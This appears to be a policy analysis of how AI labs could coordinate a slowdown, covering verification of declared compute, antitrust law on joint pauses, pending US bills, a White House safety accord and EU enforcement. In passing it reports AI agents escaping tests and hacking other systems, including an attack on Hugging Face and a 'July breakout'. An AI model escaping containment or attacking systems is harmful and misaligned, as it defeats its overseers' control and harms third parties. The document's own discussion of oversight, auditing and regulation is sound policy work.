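These checks cover only the data centres that a country declares. One of the group's options for pacing would let labs use 5% of their declared computing to make models more capable. A country that hid 5% of its chips and used them all for this purpose would roughly double its work on capabilities. Other countries would therefore have to estimate its total number of chips from sales records and intelligence, as well as inspect known sites.

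IFP has proposed ways to prepare for this. A consortium led by CAISI and industry would build hardware for testing verification methods and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. American intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign computing without permission, which would be useful even if China refused inspections. IFP also wants the two governments to use their existing talks on AI to prepare verification measures. These are only recommendations, and the auditors and monitored research centres in Plan A have not been set up.

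Internal model transparency would be easier to check. An inspector would only have to establish whether a rival's staff and outside researchers were using the same model, not how capable it was or what the rival's chips were doing. The inspector could visit the lab, run the same tasks through both staff and outside access, and compare the results. Suppose the staff version solved 80% of 400 tasks and the outside version solved 70%. Chance would typically produce a gap of only two or three percentage points, so a ten-point gap would be strong evidence that outsiders had a weaker model. The inspector could also compare digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights without revealing the weights themselves.

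No one has tried this test between American and Chinese labs, and it has two weaknesses. A lab that recognised the inspector's tasks could send only those to the full model, so the inspector would have to disguise them as ordinary work. A match also wouldn't rule out a third model the lab never declared. Finding one would again take usage logs and employees willing to talk, which may be much harder to get in China than in California.

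So far the two governments have announced something much more modest, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced it in September, during Xi Jinping's state visit, and Amodei welcomed it in a footnote to his November essay. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But the hotline doesn't let either side inspect anything, so each hears only what the other already knows and chooses to share.

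## What competition law allows and what governments might require

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, can make an agreement between competitors illegal even if everyone involved means well. A joint pause works only if labs commit to it, notify one another, verify compliance and penalise cheating. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that each of these steps helps to prove that such an agreement exists.

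### How the law judges agreements between rivals

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means they don't ask whether the agreement did any harm or had a good purpose. The standard examples are agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that most American cases fall under the rule of reason.

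The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, and the department can also bring criminal ones. State attorneys general and private parties can sue too, so a lab can't rely on the goodwill of one administration. Private parties bring most of the cases, and state or private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

The European Union makes a similar division. Article 101 of its main treaty covers agreements that restrict competition "by effect" and those that restrict it "by object", which are harmful enough by nature that regulators needn't prove effects. The article's examples include limiting "technical development". Unlike the American per se rule, Article 101 lets companies defend any agreement by showing that it brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the gains, imposes only necessary restrictions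 and leaves real competition in place. Agreements that restrict competition by object rarely meet these conditions. EU regulations also exempt many joint research projects in advance, but generally not those that limit output.

American labs would have to satisfy both American and European competition law. If they agreed to delay a model, customers in Europe would also have to wait, so an exemption from Congress wouldn't protect the labs from the European Commission.

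The table applies these rules to four agreements that labs might want to make.

| Agreement | Largely settled | Still argued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchanging safety test results | Courts weigh the effects | How much labs may reveal about unreleased models |
| Capping training together | A bare agreement to limit output is illegal | Whether a safety pause counts as one, and whether safety can excuse it |
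| Withholding a model together | Each lab may withhold its own model | Whether labs may agree on a delay, even to give the government time for tests |
| Cutting off a suspected copier | Each lab may close accounts that break its terms | Whether labs may agree to refuse the same customer |

### Exchanging safety test results

Felstead thinks that testing each other's models and reporting incidents are unlikely to raise serious competition concerns. American regulators similarly said in 2014 that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cybersecurity threats.

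Sharing safety test results can create antitrust risk because the results may also reveal commercially sensitive information. A rival that reads a report on an unreleased model learns what the model can do and perhaps when it will go on sale. Competitors that know each other's release dates or prices can compete less hard without agreeing to. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. Labs could reduce the risk by sending results only to safety staff, or through an outside body that removes commercial details.

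Uncertainty about the law may deter labs more than the law itself does. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), company lawyers can't simply authorise researchers to call their counterparts at a rival, because each exchange needs its own analysis. A busy researcher may decide it isn't worth asking. That would be a serious loss after an incident like the July breakout, because a warning is most useful in the first few days.

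### Capping training together

A lab that slows down on its own breaks no competition law, because it has made no agreement with anyone. Felstead applies this reasoning to the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pause. Voluntary pausing carries little risk, while a contract to pause could be illegal per se. Using a mutual auditor carries a risk between those two, because each lab signs only with the auditor but a failed test at one lab still stops work at another. A legally required pause is safe, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy.

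Labs could argue that a court should at least weigh the effects of a contract to pause. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to colleges' limits on televised football games, because a sports league can't exist unless its competing members agree on rules. The colleges still lost under the rule of reason. AI labs would find it harder to claim that their product depends on a joint limit.

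They would also have to persuade the court that safety can justify restricting competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a monitored AI pause, because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product. A lab might have to litigate for years before the question was settled.

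In a 2021 case that is closer to a joint pause, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Labs would say that their situation is different because cleaner exhaust would have helped the public, while the technology they were holding back could harm it. Still, the case shows that the Commission will punish an agreement to slow technical progress, even if the companies haven't fixed any prices.

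Customers have already sued the labs over a slowdown. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed the case on 18 September, hoping to represent paying users across the country. They argue that the companies reached an agreement on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay, and that slower progress makes subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a lab slowing down alone or asking Congress for an exemption.

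This evidence looks thin. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. The public statements set no speed, date or penalty, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules. But the suit came only six days after the essay, so the labs' lawyers have some reason to worry.

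### Withholding a model together

Anthropic did not need permission to withhold Mythos Preview in April. According to Just Security, labs might want to do this jointly because if three labs have similar models, a distiller needs access to only one, so restricting a release gains little time unless all three labs do it.

Labs might also want to give the government longer to test their models. A 2026 executive order asks for a voluntary 30-day review before release. A lab that allowed 90 days would give its rivals two extra months to win customers, so it might offer the longer review only if they did too.

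Either agreement would keep a finished product from paying customers, which is arguably more like an ordinary restriction on output than a limit on research is. Just Security concedes that a joint restricted release could be illegal per se. If the labs also chose the vetted users together, a security firm that they all rejected could accuse them of a boycott.

### Cutting off a suspected copier

An agreement among competitors to refuse the same customer is a group boycott, and courts have not always excused boycotts that had good reasons. In the 1930s, American dressmakers refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled against them and added that they would have lost even if copying had been unlawful. Since 1985 the Court has been more willing to weigh the reasons for a boycott, but less so when the companies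 have market power or control something that competitors need, as the leading AI labs might well do.

Labs have a better case than the dressmakers did when a distiller uses fake accounts, because companies often cooperate against fraud. The antitrust risk is lower if labs share only warning signs, such as suspicious network addresses or patterns of use, and each lab decides for itself whether to close an account. Separate decisions also give some protection to a customer whom one lab wrongly suspects.

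So far the labs seem to have stopped well short of joint action. Just Security quotes Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, as testifying that its members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The exchange of information that Bloomberg reported in April may therefore have been narrower than it sounded.

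### Ways to make cooperation safer

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that labs already have more room to work together on safety than the antitrust debate suggests. The existing options protect different things from the proposed ones.

| Remedy | What it offers | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New guidelines with safe harbours | Regulators say in advance which cooperation they won't challenge | Don't bind states or private plaintiffs |
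| Advance clearance from the Justice Department | A letter saying whether it intends to sue | Can take months, and the department can change its mind |
| The research-venture law of 1984, later widened | Guarantees the rule of reason, and actual instead of triple damages for projects the partners register | Requires a contract and excludes limits on output |
| An agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence against antitrust claims for work the president approves | Needs a president who wants the agreement |
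| A new exemption | Protection in court, including against private suits | Congress has to pass it |

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The guidelines' safe harbours would not have helped the leading labs much. One covered partners with no more than 20% of a market between them, and another covered joint research only if at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work.

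American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* reports that the two agencies opened an inquiry into replacement guidance on 23 February 2026. In the meantime, they advised companies to consult the statutes and past cases. RAND and several other organisations asked the agencies to address AI safety, but the agencies had issued nothing on it by August.

A government body could also bring the companies together. Huamani reports that Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between labs or at least to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Existing plans focus on outside threats. ProMarket mentions a proposed centre where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would share security information. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October members of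 both parties proposed a bill that would produce federal guidance on distillation and convene companies to work on cyber defence. These forums might help labs catch those who copy their models, but neither is meant to set the pace of AI.

### The exemption before Congress

The most detailed remedy is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would let companies exchange information, software, data and staff to deal with certain AI security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI without waiting for approval, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restrictions.

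The risks on the list are:

- theft, distillation or military use by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, control or switch off an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these;
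- weak security that could let intruders cause such harm or work for one of the four countries.

The item on self-improvement would let labs use the exemption for a joint speed limit like Amodei's, as well as for joint testing or a coordinated delay. It is less certain that they could use it to cut off a copier. The part of the bill on exchanging information doesn't permit boycotts, so labs would probably have to describe the cut-off as a limit on use and notify the department. The distillation clause also covers only the four named countries, so a copier in France or California would usually fall outside it.

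A company that used the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. This could be difficult, because a delay that reduces danger may also save money. Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed its next model, and a plaintiff would cite a reaction like that. The department could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk, for example by letting a careless lab take the lead.

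The bill has two gaps. It sets no maximum length for a delay, and it keeps the notices secret. Customers and smaller competitors are the most likely to challenge a bad agreement, but they might not know it existed.

Google supports the bill, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). So does the Law Reform Institute, which had earlier made a similar proposal. The Just Security article comes from people who worked through the institute.

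The exemption had not become law by early December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, an earlier proposal by House Republican Bob Latta, would protect companies that exchange information to coordinate a delay. The Senate bill would also protect the agreement itself. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing in September that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

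Its supporters rely on the precedent of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gave companies a similar exemption for information about cyberattacks. A stopgap keeps that law in force only until 11 December, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The Trump administration is also hostile to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" is the familiar charge that limits protect incumbents. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, and Felstead hoped in March that he might welcome new ones. But Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubts the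 sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption.

The two requests are compatible, since labs might want an exemption only until a law is in place. Ferguson's suspicion is more reasonable if the exemption would last indefinitely, because the labs might then lose interest in the law.

### The proposed joint safety body

The labs began talking without an exemption from competition law. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, describes private discussions in September between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about a new safety body for the industry. The body could set common standards and perhaps checkpoints that labs would have to pass as their models became more powerful.

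A day later, Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, as saying that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks and that this mattered more than first obtaining an antitrust exemption. He compared it to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. But government is involved in much of that cooperation. The main American forum for it, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, has one leader from the Federal Aviation Administration and one from the industry.

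The legal risk would depend on what the body did. Publishing a common test for biological risks would be fairly safe. A binding checkpoint that stopped a lab from training its next model would limit output. American law guarantees that standards organisations are judged under the rule of reason, but only if they are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. The guarantee doesn't cover the companies taking part. A private club of three labs would probably not qualify, and one that wrote standards its smaller rivals couldn't afford to meet would risk a lawsuit.

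### The White House accord

Two weeks after those reports, the White House produced an accord that more companies could sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day.

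The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
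3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This resembles how large companies audit their accounts. It applies during training, so it covers internal models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. But as Mascellino describes it, the accord sets no limit on how fast labs advance and specifies no test result that would oblige one to stop, so a lab could satisfy all four layers while racing. It also doesn't commit companies to share findings, incident reports or models with rivals.

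The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which could be a starting point for the proposed joint body. The president's approval would not protect them if those meetings broke competition law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and approved of their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court said that only Congress could have made the scheme legal.

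The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding". It acknowledges that laws might eventually follow. Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled, writing that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### What binding rules would change

A law could limit every lab without any agreement between them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table compares the bills with a proposed ban and two European measures.

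| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on release | Effect on speed and coordination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, not law | Government could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill, not law | Advanced models would need approval first | No lab could gain by skipping the check |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government could block dangerous models | Government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
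| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill, not law | Would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits | Would pause advanced AI development |
| EU AI Act | Law, with powers over general-purpose models since 2 August | Commission can restrict access to the EU market | Common duties to test models and reduce risks, but no speed limit |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal | None yet | Countries would agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks |

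The FRONTIER Act comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill, as introduced, would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers. That would turn part of the White House accord into law. Kitson reports that OpenAI supports Obernolte and Trahan's wider framework.

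The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counted a model's risks as acceptable if its expected benefits outweighed them, so a very useful model could have passed despite a substantial chance of catastrophe. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would do more to stop labs from rushing releases, because they would all face the same check. But approval at release doesn't by itself restrain a lab that keeps its best model internal, so labs could respond by releasing less.

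The SAFE AI draft, which has one Republican backer, comes closest to the pacing proposals. It would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race partly because they consider only their own losses, so liability could make a lab slow down even without an agreement. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time if AI is about to improve itself.

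The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go furthest. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

The EU's measure is the only one in the table that is in force. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) explains that the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agents that escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's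 research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU's powers would begin only when a model leaves the lab and would not cover the strongest internal models.

Britain wants to start with an international agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out Andy Burnham's plan to seek a Manchester Compact while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and the American bills can't bind both countries. So far the compact is a list of principles that no country has been asked to ratify.

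### Who should set the limits

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should not police itself. He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere and agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. But he thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise any that hindered it.

Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators, who lack the government backing that bank supervisors have. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth of what the lab's engineers earn to apply for jobs there, but they would lose their independence if the lab's funders matched the engineers' pay. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. METR avoids part of this problem by taking no payment for its assessments, but its staff could still leave for a lab.

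Karpf would rather rely on the government. He cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's view that the commission could already do much more to enforce existing rules and hold companies liable for harm. The commission could do this without a new law from Congress if it were willing to act.

The labs and Karpf disagree less about government than this suggests. Amodei also wants binding rules, because a voluntary limit fails if one lab ignores it, and an agreement by all the labs to follow it may be illegal. Altman thinks labs can begin before the law changes. They disagree more about who writes the rules. Regulators need the labs' knowledge to set a sensible threshold, and a lab that supplies it can influence them to choose a threshold it already meets.

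Government control also carries risks. In June, the administration restricted Anthropic's models for 18 days without publishing a specific reason. A regulator with the power to block any frontier model could use that power against a company that had criticised the president, or approve a favoured company's model too easily. The exemption bill carries a similar risk on a smaller scale, because the Justice Department would decide in private which agreements to challenge.

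Written criteria, published reasons and a right of appeal would make such abuses harder. But these safeguards would work slowly, and the leading labs are only weeks or months apart. A lab whose model the government wrongly blocked could lose its lead before a court heard the case.
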